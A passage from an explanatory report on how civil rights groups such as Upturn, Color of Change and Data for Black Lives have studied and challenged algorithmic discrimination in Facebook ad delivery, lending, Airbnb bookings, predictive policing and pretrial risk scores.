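Upturn's best-known experiment concerned advertising on Facebook. An advertiser chooses an audience, such as all adults in North Carolina, and Facebook then decides which members of that audience see the ad. Facebook runs an auction for each ad space, but the highest bid doesn't always win, because Facebook also considers how likely the user is to respond.

In 2016 the news organization ProPublica placed housing ads on Facebook that excluded people by "ethnic affinity", which showed that advertisers could discriminate when choosing an audience. *Discrimination through optimization* (Ali, Korolova and colleagues, 2019) examined whether Facebook's delivery of an ad could skew its audience when the advertiser had excluded nobody. Two of the six authors worked at Upturn, and the idea came from early experiments by Hannah Masuga, a graduate fellow there. The other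 four were at Northeastern University and the University of Southern California. The Data Transparency Lab and the National Science Foundation helped fund the research.

The team spent more than $8,500 on ads. Their method for the job ads worked like this:

1. They aimed every ad at the same audience, with the same budget and bidding strategy, and ran the ads at the same time. Competition from other advertisers should then have affected all of them alike.
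2. They changed only the content, meaning the text, picture and link.
3. They took the numbers of men and women reached from Facebook's own reports.
4. Facebook does not report viewers' race, so they used North Carolina voter records, which do. They uploaded white voters from one set of areas, including Raleigh, and Black voters from another, including Charlotte. Facebook reports delivery by area, so they counted a viewer in Raleigh as white and one in Charlotte as Black.
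5. They compared the ads with each other instead of with a 50–50 split, because Black and white voters may not use Facebook at the same rate.

The researchers advertised 11 kinds of job, with five different pictures for each. In the most extreme cases, ads for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 90 percent male and 72 percent white, while ads for supermarket cashiers reached one that was 85 percent female. An ad for cheap houses to buy reached an audience that was an estimated 49 percent white, compared with an estimated 27 percent for luxury rentals.

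To find the cause, the team took pictures that would stereotypically interest men or women and made them 98 percent transparent, so that viewers saw only a white square. With all US adults eligible, Facebook still showed the "male" pictures to an audience that was about 60 percent male, and the "female" ones to an audience that was about 45 percent male. Users could not have been reacting to pictures they couldn't see, so Facebook's software was very probably classifying the images itself. The same ad could also reach more than 55 percent men on a very low budget and less than 45 percent on a high one, which fits the theory that women cost more to reach.

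The results for race are weaker than those for sex. About 10 percent of deliveries went to people outside the chosen areas, whose race the team couldn't infer, and the method covered only Black and white voters in one state. The job ads have a more serious problem. If people around Raleigh are keener on lumber jobs than people around Charlotte, whatever their race, the results will show a racial difference. The team ran each housing ad again with the areas swapped to cancel out local tastes, but didn't do this for the job ads. The housing comparison is therefore better evidence about race. The finding that the lumber ads' audience was 90 percent male doesn't depend on location.

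Ali and colleagues measured who saw the ads but not who applied for the jobs. They did not claim that all ads for lumber jobs reach mostly white men, or that every skewed audience is unlawful.

### The settlements with Facebook

Facebook reached the first legal settlements in March 2019, about two weeks before the study appeared, so the experiment did not cause them. They resolved several cases, including ones brought by the ACLU and the National Fair Housing Alliance. Facebook agreed to stop advertisers from targeting housing, job and credit ads by age, gender or ZIP code. The litigants and the journalists who had exposed the problem deserve the credit.

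Those terms restricted what advertisers could choose but did little to change Facebook's delivery software. Ali and colleagues warned that these restrictions could make delivery matter more, because advertisers would pick broader audiences and leave more of the selection to Facebook.

The federal case over delivery also began before the study. It grew out of a 2018 complaint by a housing department official, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Justice Department announces settlement with Meta, formerly Facebook* (2022). When the housing department sued in March 2019, Facebook replied that it had "no evidence" that ad delivery caused discrimination. The study supplied public evidence within days. In June 2022 the Justice Department announced a settlement with Meta, Facebook's renamed parent company, in its first case against algorithmic discrimination under the Fair Housing Act. The study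 probably helped, since it supported a central claim in the government's case, but the government also had its own investigators.

To comply, Meta built the Variance Reduction System. As a housing ad runs, the system compares the people seeing it with the people eligible to see it. Meta (2023) described the aim as making the two groups match more closely. If women make up 55 percent of the eligible audience but only 40 percent of the views, for example, the system adjusts the bids so that the ad wins more auctions to be shown to women. It does the same for race, which it has to estimate.

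The settlement required that, by the end of 2023, the gap between the eligible and actual audiences be 10 percent or less for 91.7 percent of housing ads when measured by sex, and for 81 percent when measured by race. The Justice Department and Meta chose the consultancy Guidehouse to check the results. Meta also volunteered to use the system for job and credit ads.

### Did Meta's system work?

Meta's system did what the settlement required for housing ads. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025), by researchers at Princeton and the University of Southern California, tested the system by running identical ads with and without it. The researchers switched it on by labeling ads for other things, such as golf or a hair product, as housing ads. In all 18 comparisons by race, the gap was above 10 percent without the system and below 10 percent with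 it.

The voluntary extension to job and credit ads changed the audience much less. With the system off, the hair product ad's audience was 60 to 65 percent Black. That share fell to about 43 percent when the researchers labeled the ad as housing, but only to 55 to 60 percent when they labeled it as a job or credit ad.

The system also cut the number of people reached by an average of 9.8 percent across all 36 pairs of ads and raised the cost of reaching them by 12 percent. In four of six comparisons for the hair product ad, both groups saw less of it, which researchers call "leveling down". The paired ads went to different random samples of voters, so competition from other advertisers may explain some of the difference, although the team repeated each test three times.

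The settlement had further gaps. It counted views instead of people, so an ad seen once each by 100 men and 100 times by one woman would count as equal. It also gave small and large ads the same weight, so Meta could have met the 81 percent target for race while exempting the largest 19 percent of ads. In a sample of political ads that the researchers used as a stand-in, the largest 19 percent accounted for 79 percent of all views. The researchers found that the terms allowed this, but did not find that Meta had done it.

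In 2025, Upturn turned these results into standards that lawyers and enforcement agencies could use. In *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, Ebadolahi (2025) argues that platforms should count people reached, cover large campaigns as well as small ones, avoid leveling down and give independent auditors enough data to check the results. Ebadolahi also wants platforms to ask users which ads they would like to see and act on the answers. That could conflict with the goal of equal reach, because if more men than women ask for lumber job ads, honoring their requests would bring back some of the skew.

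The Justice Department's web page on the case lists Guidehouse reports up to December 2024. Court oversight was due to end on June 27, 2026. Unless the parties extended it, the settlement no longer stops Meta from weakening the system or switching it off. Meta separately limits ad targeting, and in January 2025 it widened the category of credit ads to cover financial products and services generally.

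### Payday loans and Google's ad ban

Upturn's early work on credit also concerned advertising. Someone who searched online for help with the rent might click an ad for a quick loan and land on a "lead generator", a site that collects personal and bank details and sells them to lenders. Upturn's *Led Astray* (2015) traced this trade and found that the ads also reached people in states where payday loans were illegal.

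In May 2016 Google announced a ban on ads for loans due within 60 days and, in the United States, for loans with an annual rate of 36 percent or more. The ban took effect that July. Upturn had helped document problems with such ads, but it was one of several groups pressing for change. Google quoted the president of the Leadership Conference in its announcement, and Facebook had banned payday loan ads in 2015, before Upturn published its report.

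### Less discriminatory algorithms

Upturn's later work on credit concerns how lenders choose among applicants. Rieke and Bogen explain that in employment law, even after an employer has justified its practice, an applicant can win a disparate impact case by proposing an alternative that would serve the employer's purpose with less harm. But rejected applicants rarely have enough access to the software to design a better version.

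*Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024), by Emily Black, Logan Koepke and colleagues, two of them from Upturn, argues that companies should have to search for less discriminatory algorithms themselves in lending, hiring and housing. The argument rests on the fact that many machine learning models can be equally accurate overall while making mistakes about different people.

Imagine 1,000 loan applicants, 500 white and 500 Black. 400 of the white applicants and 350 of the Black applicants would repay a loan. The lender can choose between two models.

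| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| White applicants approved | 420 (84%) | 385 (77%) |
| Black applicants approved | 280 (56%) | 315 (63%) |
| Approval gap | 28 points | 14 points |
| Approved applicants who repay | 630 | 630 |
| Approved applicants who default | 70 | 70 |
| Correct decisions | 81% | 81% |

If the loans are all the same size, the lender earns the same with either model. Perhaps Model A relies on the length of a person's credit history, while Model B also looks at rent payments. A lender that checks only accuracy could pick Model A without noticing the gap, and would have a hard time explaining why it needed that model. But Model B approves 35 fewer white applicants than Model A, and some of them would have repaid.

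Lenders usually compare several models before choosing one, so also measuring approval gaps should add fairly little to their costs. They can still object that searching for a model with smaller gaps means paying to build, test and document extra models. The burden is heavier for a small lender that buys its model from a vendor, so in that case it makes more sense for the vendor to search.

A better objection is that a model that looks fairer on last year's applicants may not be fairer on next year's, especially if the gap is small or the data include few Black borrowers. Testing the model on applicants it was not trained on, and checking it again after launch, addresses much of this problem. It doesn't settle how much accuracy a lender should give up when the fairer model is slightly less accurate. The law firm Relman Colfax and the online lender Upstart reached an impasse over roughly this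 question in 2024, after the firm had monitored Upstart's model under an agreement with civil rights and consumer groups.

The legal doubts are harder to resolve. A lender must know or estimate applicants' race to compare approval gaps, and it then chooses a model partly because of the result. Critics regard this as disparate treatment. Supporters reply that neither model uses race to score anyone. They can also cite *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). In that case, the Supreme Court ruled against a city that threw out a promotion test after seeing the results by race, but said that employers may consider fairness to all groups while designing a test. But *Ricci* was an employment case, and the Court has never decided whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers disparate impact.

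Federal agencies are under orders to give disparate impact low priority, so a lender that skips the search faces little risk of federal enforcement for now, but states can still act. In July 2025, Massachusetts announced a $2.5 million settlement with the student lender Earnest, which it had accused of failing to test its lending model for unequal effects.

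## Color of Change, Data for Black Lives and the case against policing algorithms

Upturn tests systems and takes the results to regulators and companies, but Color of Change and Data for Black Lives do little testing of their own. Color of Change usually picks a company or a public official, makes a specific demand and gets its members to press for it. Data for Black Lives brings together a network of thousands of scientists and activists, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *Data for Black Lives* page. Ford gave both groups flexible grants.

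### Facebook's civil rights audit

Color of Change (2020) says it first asked Facebook for a civil rights audit in 2017. Their dispute began the year before, when Baltimore County police, during a standoff with Korryn Gaines, a 23-year-old Black woman, asked Facebook to take down her accounts. Facebook did so, and the police killed her later in the standoff. In April 2018, Muslim Advocates (2018) and Color of Change publicly called for an independent audit, and Facebook agreed on May 2.

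Facebook had not promised to publish the results. That November, the press revealed that Facebook had hired Definers, a consulting firm that tried to discredit Color of Change by linking it to the billionaire George Soros. Days later, the group met Facebook's chief operating officer, Sheryl Sandberg, and secured a commitment to release an early report. Axios' *Facebook to offer early look at parts of civil rights audit* (2018) noted that Facebook had not yet met any of the group's other requests, such as firing its top policy executive.

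Laura Murphy, a former ACLU executive, led the audit with Megan Cacace of the law firm Relman Colfax. They heard from more than 100 civil rights organizations over two years. *Facebook's Civil Rights Audit* (Murphy and Cacace, 2020) devotes one of its seven chapters to algorithms. Facebook's Fairness Flow tool looked for gaps in a model's training data and checked whether its predictions were equally accurate for different groups. During India's 2019 elections, Facebook used a model to find political posts that human reviewers should check. Staff used Fairness Flow to compare the model's accuracy across languages and regions, because a language would have received too few reviewers if the model had underrated the risk of its posts.

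Use of the tool was voluntary, and some teams had no access to it. Murphy and Cacace could not say whether it worked, partly because it was new and partly because Facebook had not given them full access to the details. They wanted fairness checks to be compulsory for every team that built a model. Facebook was still debating whether to collect or estimate users' race, which it would need for comparisons by race. The auditors replied that the company could require training and representative test data in the meantime.

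Murphy and Cacace relied largely on what Facebook told them about its models and did not test the models themselves, so their review was not an algorithm audit like the one Upturn's staff helped run on Facebook's ads. Their recommendations were also not binding (Los Angeles Times, 2020). Facebook hired a vice president for civil rights in January 2021, though Color of Change had wanted someone at the very top of the company. In November 2023, Facebook broke up the Responsible AI team that had developed the fairness tools.

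Color of Change has claimed slightly too much credit for the audit. Its *The Black Tech Agenda* (2024) says that the advertiser boycott the group co-led in the summer of 2020 forced Facebook to release the final report. But the group's 2020 timeline dates Facebook's promise to publish to the November 2018 meeting, a year and a half before the boycott. The auditors confirm that Facebook did not commit to publishing until advocates applied pressure, and Color of Change was among the most persistent of those advocates.

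### Project Lighthouse

Color of Change had more success with Airbnb. In a field experiment, Edelman, Luca and Svirsky (2015) sent Airbnb hosts booking requests that differed only in the guest's name. Hosts were about 16 percent less likely to accept guests with distinctively African-American names. Color of Change pressed Airbnb for a civil rights audit, which Murphy carried out in 2016. The group later helped the company design Project Lighthouse, a tool for measuring such gaps in acceptance on its platform.

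Hosts react to the race they think a guest is, so that is what Airbnb set out to measure. It also wanted to avoid building a list of its customers' races. *Measuring Discrepancies in Airbnb Guest Acceptance Rates Using Anonymized Demographic Data* (2022) describes the procedure:

1. Airbnb counts how many of each US guest's requests hosts accepted and rejected.
2. It blurs the counts until every guest has at least one double. If one guest has 1 rejection and a similar guest has 2, both become 1.5. Airbnb drops a guest with 11 acceptances if nobody else comes close.
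3. It gives each remaining guest a random number. The number, first name and profile photo go into an encrypted file that only an outside research partner can open, and Airbnb keeps no link between the number and the guest's account.
4. People at the research partner look at each name and photo and record the race they perceive. Airbnb does not let them use software for this.
5. The partner sends back the numbers and perceived races, which Airbnb joins to the blurred counts. If all the guests in a set of doubles have the same perceived race, Airbnb randomly changes a label. Otherwise anyone who worked out which set a guest belonged to would also learn that guest's perceived race.
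6. Airbnb deletes the exchanged files, removes the random numbers and compares the groups. It deletes the remaining data after 30 days.

Protecting privacy makes the results somewhat less accurate. The paper illustrates the method with five guests whose requests hosts accepted 74 percent of the time. Dropping the unusual fifth guest lowers that rate to 55 percent. With many thousands of guests the distortion is far smaller, and Airbnb ran simulations to check that it could still detect a gap. *Measuring Data Quality for Project Lighthouse* (Bloomston, Burke and colleagues, 2025) describes further checks that Airbnb uses as it extends the tool beyond bookings. Cacace, who co-led the Facebook audit, is a co-author.

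The latest results, in Airbnb's *2024 Project Lighthouse Update* (2024), show how often guests got the place they tried to reserve:

| Perceived race | 2021 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Asian | 93.4% | 95.7% |
| Black | 91.4% | 94.8% |
| Latino/Hispanic | 93.4% | 95.8% |
| White | 94.1% | 96.2% |
| Other or unknown | 93.2% | 95.8% |

In 2021, Black guests on Airbnb failed to get their booking 8.6 percent of the time and white guests 5.9 percent, so Black guests were 46 percent more likely to fail. By 2023 the rates had fallen to 5.2 and 3.8 percent, but Black guests were still 37 percent more likely to fail. Airbnb stresses that the gap nearly halved, from 2.7 percentage points to 1.4. Much of the improvement came from booking becoming easier for everyone, because Airbnb let more guests use Instant Book, which needs no approval from the host, and made pending requests harder for hosts to overlook.

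The figures don't isolate discrimination by hosts. Airbnb had found that Black and Latino guests were less likely to have reviews, which lowers anyone's chances. Still, few companies have published anything comparable, and Facebook told its auditors that it was studying Airbnb's approach. Color of Change praised Airbnb in *Progress Report Shows Airbnb is a Model for Big Tech Collaboration*, a response to an earlier review, but wanted the company to disclose how it works with police. The group also complained that the review ignored Airbnb's part in gentrification.

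### What Color of Change wants from lawmakers

Color of Change launched its first Black Tech Agenda in 2022 with the support of Senator Elizabeth Warren and others. The 2024 version goes much further on AI. The group wants Congress to pass the Algorithmic Accountability Act, which would require companies to review their automated systems for hiring, housing and credit and fix the harms they find. It also wants notices when AI contributes to a decision, a public register of the government's AI systems and federal staff to support audits. In comments to the federal standards agency NIST, Color of Change argued that the developer and the user of a system should share liability, so that neither could blame the other.

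In criminal justice, the group wants to ban police use of facial recognition, predictive policing, and algorithms that influence pretrial release, sentencing or parole. Its examples include Porcha Woodruff, whom Detroit police arrested for carjacking in February 2023, when she was eight months pregnant, after facial recognition software wrongly matched her.

Congress has not enacted these bans. The AI Civil Rights Act comes closest to meeting the agenda's demands on hiring and credit. When Democrats reintroduced the bill, Yvette Clarke, the chair of the Congressional Black Caucus, spoke of Black Americans applying for loans and jobs, according to TheGrio's *Democrats introduce AI Civil Rights Act to protect Black Americans and others* (2025). At the start of 2027, Color of Change's policing demands remain unmet and its Ford funding is uncertain.

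### "Data weapons"

Yeshimabeit Milner, the founder of Data for Black Lives, began working with data through organizing. Milner helped survey mothers about their treatment at a local hospital, and after years of campaigning, the resulting report persuaded the hospital's leaders to change their policies. Data for Black Lives promotes this use of data and opposes what Milner calls data weapons, meaning any technology used to surveil, police and criminalize Black and Brown communities.

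*Introducing #NoMoreDataWeapons* (Watkins, 2021) traces these tools to the records that enslavers kept to prevent escape and revolt. After slavery, landowners used debt calculations to keep sharecroppers on the land, and in the 1950s Mississippi set up a state commission to spy on civil rights leaders. The group's website also describes redlining, the denial of loans to Black neighborhoods, as a "data-driven enterprise" (quoted in Grant, 2023, *Love Data Week Day 5*). On this account, algorithmic racism continues an old practice with new technology, and a more accurate model would only make the control more efficient.

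The campaign demanded an end to building data weapons, investing in them and presenting them as neutral. It planned to teach communities how to organize against the tools, collect stories from people affected and support local policy campaigns. It also planned to compile a dataset of the technologies used in each location, with help from the Electronic Frontier Foundation. The campaign's list of technologies includes crime forecasting, gang databases, drones and welfare records that agencies share with police.

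Body-worn cameras are also on the list, but the civil rights groups at the Table took a different approach to them. According to the Ford Foundation, 34 organizations backed principles for using the cameras, and a scorecard rated the safeguards in 75 cities.

The history is good evidence that officials have repeatedly used records against Black people, but weaker evidence about any particular device. Camera footage can help convict a protester or a police officer, depending on who controls it, and a label that covers all these technologies does little to help a city council choose between them. Still, police departments usually control the footage, so it is reasonable to include cameras under it.

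The group has kept the campaign going mainly through events. Milner spoke about it at an Ohio State law symposium in March 2024, according to Data for Black Lives. A panel at the group's third conference, *D4BL III*, brought together activists, lawyers and technologists opposed to data weapons. The panelists included Kyle Bibby, whom Color of Change thanks in its 2024 agenda.

### How crime forecasts can feed on arrests

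Place-based predictive policing uses past crime records to forecast where crime will happen, so police can patrol there. Suppose a city has two districts, North and South, with 100 drug offenses each per month. Nobody reports these offenses, so police learn of one only when a patrol comes across it. Each patrol finds two a month. The city happens to start with 12 patrols in South and 8 in North, and every month its software moves two patrols to the district with more recorded crime.

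| Month | Patrols in South | Patrols in North | Arrests in South | Arrests in North |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 8 | 24 | 16 |
| 2 | 14 | 6 | 28 | 12 |
| 3 | 16 | 4 | 32 | 8 |
| 4 | 18 | 2 | 36 | 4 |

By the fourth month, South appears to have nine times as much crime as North, though the two districts have been identical throughout. Each month's arrests seem to confirm the last forecast. Dividing patrols in proportion to arrests would not widen the gap, but it would keep the split at 12 and 8 forever.

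Kristian Lum and William Isaac found a similar pattern with real data in *To Predict and Serve?* (2016). They ran a published version of the algorithm behind PredPol, a leading predictive policing product, on drug arrests in Oakland. The algorithm would have directed police toward Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although survey data suggested both groups used drugs at similar rates.

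PredPol's defenders answered that the company did not use drug arrests. It relied on crimes such as burglary and car theft, which victims report whether or not a patrol is nearby. This weakens the loop considerably but doesn't remove it, because people in some neighborhoods call the police less often, and officers on patrol also file reports.

The defenders' best evidence is a randomized trial in Los Angeles. Officers followed the algorithm's map on some days and one drawn by police analysts on others. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (2018), by Jeffrey Brantingham, Matthew Valasek and George Mohler, reports no significant difference in the racial makeup of arrests. But the analysts worked from the same crime records, so the trial shows only that the software was no more biased than they were. Brantingham and Mohler also co-founded PredPol.

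### The joint statements

In August 2016, David Robinson and Logan Koepke of Upturn published *Stuck in a Pattern*, a review of predictive policing in the 50 largest US police forces. At least 20 had used such a system, and at least 11 more had considered one. Robinson and Koepke found that police and vendors disclosed little about how the systems worked and that hardly anyone had tested vendors' claims. They also warned that crime records partly measure what police do, as in the two-district example.

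Seventeen organizations, including Color of Change, the ACLU and the NAACP, released a joint statement the same day. They objected to secrecy, the lack of checks on racial impact and the risk that officers would treat a forecast as grounds for stopping someone. They also said police used forecasts mainly to step up enforcement, when the same data could help identify places that needed social services. Among other things, they suggested predicting which officers were likely to commit misconduct.

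The 2016 signers did not call for a ban, but the position had hardened by July 2018, when more than 100 groups issued a statement on pretrial risk assessment. Courts use these tools to estimate whether a defendant will miss a hearing or be arrested again if released before trial. One widely used tool, the Public Safety Assessment, scores people from 1 to 6 based on nine factors, including age, past convictions and missed court dates. It does not use race, but a person who lived in South and carried drugs would be more likely to have a conviction than someone who did the same in North.

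The 2018 signers said courts should not use the tools at all, but set conditions for courts that would use them anyway. Under these conditions, a score would never be a reason to jail someone without a full hearing, independent experts would check the tool regularly with community input, and defense lawyers would be able to see how it works and challenge it.

### Can a score be fairer than a judge?

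Defenders of risk scores compare them with judges, who may have a few minutes per case and may differ in strictness. They argue that a score at least treats two defendants with the same record alike. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg and colleagues simulated an algorithm's decisions using hundreds of thousands of New York City cases. They found that it could have jailed up to 42 percent fewer people with no increase in missed court dates, the outcome New York judges were supposed to consider.

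Judges rarely use scores as the simulation assumes. The legal scholar Megan Stevenson studied Kentucky, which made risk assessment mandatory in 2011. Releases rose slightly at first, then fell back as judges returned to their old habits and often overruled the tool's recommendations. In New Jersey, by contrast, the pretrial jail population fell by 44 percent between the end of 2015 and the end of 2018, after the state adopted the Public Safety Assessment. But New Jersey almost eliminated cash bail at the same time, which probably explains much of the drop. Black people still made up 54 percent of its jail population, the same share as before.

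People also disagree about what makes a risk score fair. In 2016 ProPublica examined COMPAS, a risk tool used in Broward County, Florida. Among defendants with no new arrest within two years, the tool had rated 45 percent of Black defendants as higher risk, but only 23 percent of white defendants. The company behind COMPAS replied that defendants with the same score were later arrested at similar rates, whatever their race. Both were right, and researchers have since proved that when two groups have different arrest rates, no imperfect score can meet both standards. Choosing between the standards is a political decision, which a vendor has usually made before a court buys the product.

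### Regulate or abolish?

Advocates of regulation argue that banning a tool leaves the underlying bias in place and makes it harder to see, because outsiders can test a risk score on thousands of cases but can examine little of a judge's instincts. They have a cautionary example in California, where voters in November 2020 rejected a law that would have replaced cash bail with risk assessment. Some civil rights groups and the bail industry had opposed the law, and the state kept cash bail.

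Abolitionists answer that officials can change a tool once everyone has accepted it. In 2017 Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) changed the software that advised its officers whether to detain immigrants so that it never recommended release. Audits and standards would not have prevented this, because the agency controlled the settings. Abolitionists also fear that certifying a tool as fair would help police departments win larger surveillance budgets.

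The case for abolition seems stronger for predictive policing than for pretrial scores. The evidence that forecasts reduce crime is mixed, and a city can still send patrols where people ask for them if it stops using forecasts. Courts must decide whom to release with or without scores. Illinois took a middle course in September 2023, when it abolished cash bail and allowed judges to consider a score but not to detain anyone based on it alone.

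### Which places dropped the tools

Many of the best-known predictive policing programs have closed:

- Los Angeles ended LASER, which gave people points for their criminal history and contacts with police, in 2019, and PredPol in 2020. Color of Change credits public pressure. Local activists had campaigned for years and the police department's inspector general had criticized both programs, but the police chief blamed the pandemic's effect on the budget for the end of PredPol.
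- Chicago retired its list of people likely to be involved in shootings in 2019. Researchers at RAND had found that an early version did not reduce their risk of being killed but did make them more likely to be arrested for a shooting.
- Santa Cruz, California, an early PredPol customer, banned predictive policing in June 2020. New Orleans and Oakland passed bans within the next year.
- The sheriff's office in Pasco County, Florida, had sent deputies to the homes of people it expected to commit crimes. In a December 2024 settlement, it admitted that it had violated residents' constitutional rights.
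- ICE dropped a plan for software that would predict which immigrants might commit crimes in May 2018, after a campaign that the Table helped organize.

In October 2023, The Markup checked 23,631 predictions that PredPol, by then called Geolitica, had made for Plainfield, New Jersey, and found that fewer than half a percent matched a reported crime. The company closed at the end of that year. SoundThinking, which sells gunshot detectors and its own patrol-planning software, took over Geolitica's engineers and some of its technology.

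Pretrial scores have lasted better. New Jersey and Kentucky built them into statewide systems, and critics have had more success limiting the scores' role in decisions than removing them. The civil rights groups have meanwhile turned their attention to other forms of surveillance. Akinwumi and colleagues include an essay on ICE's use of technology companies for mass surveillance, and another on why state law matters while federal protections are weak.
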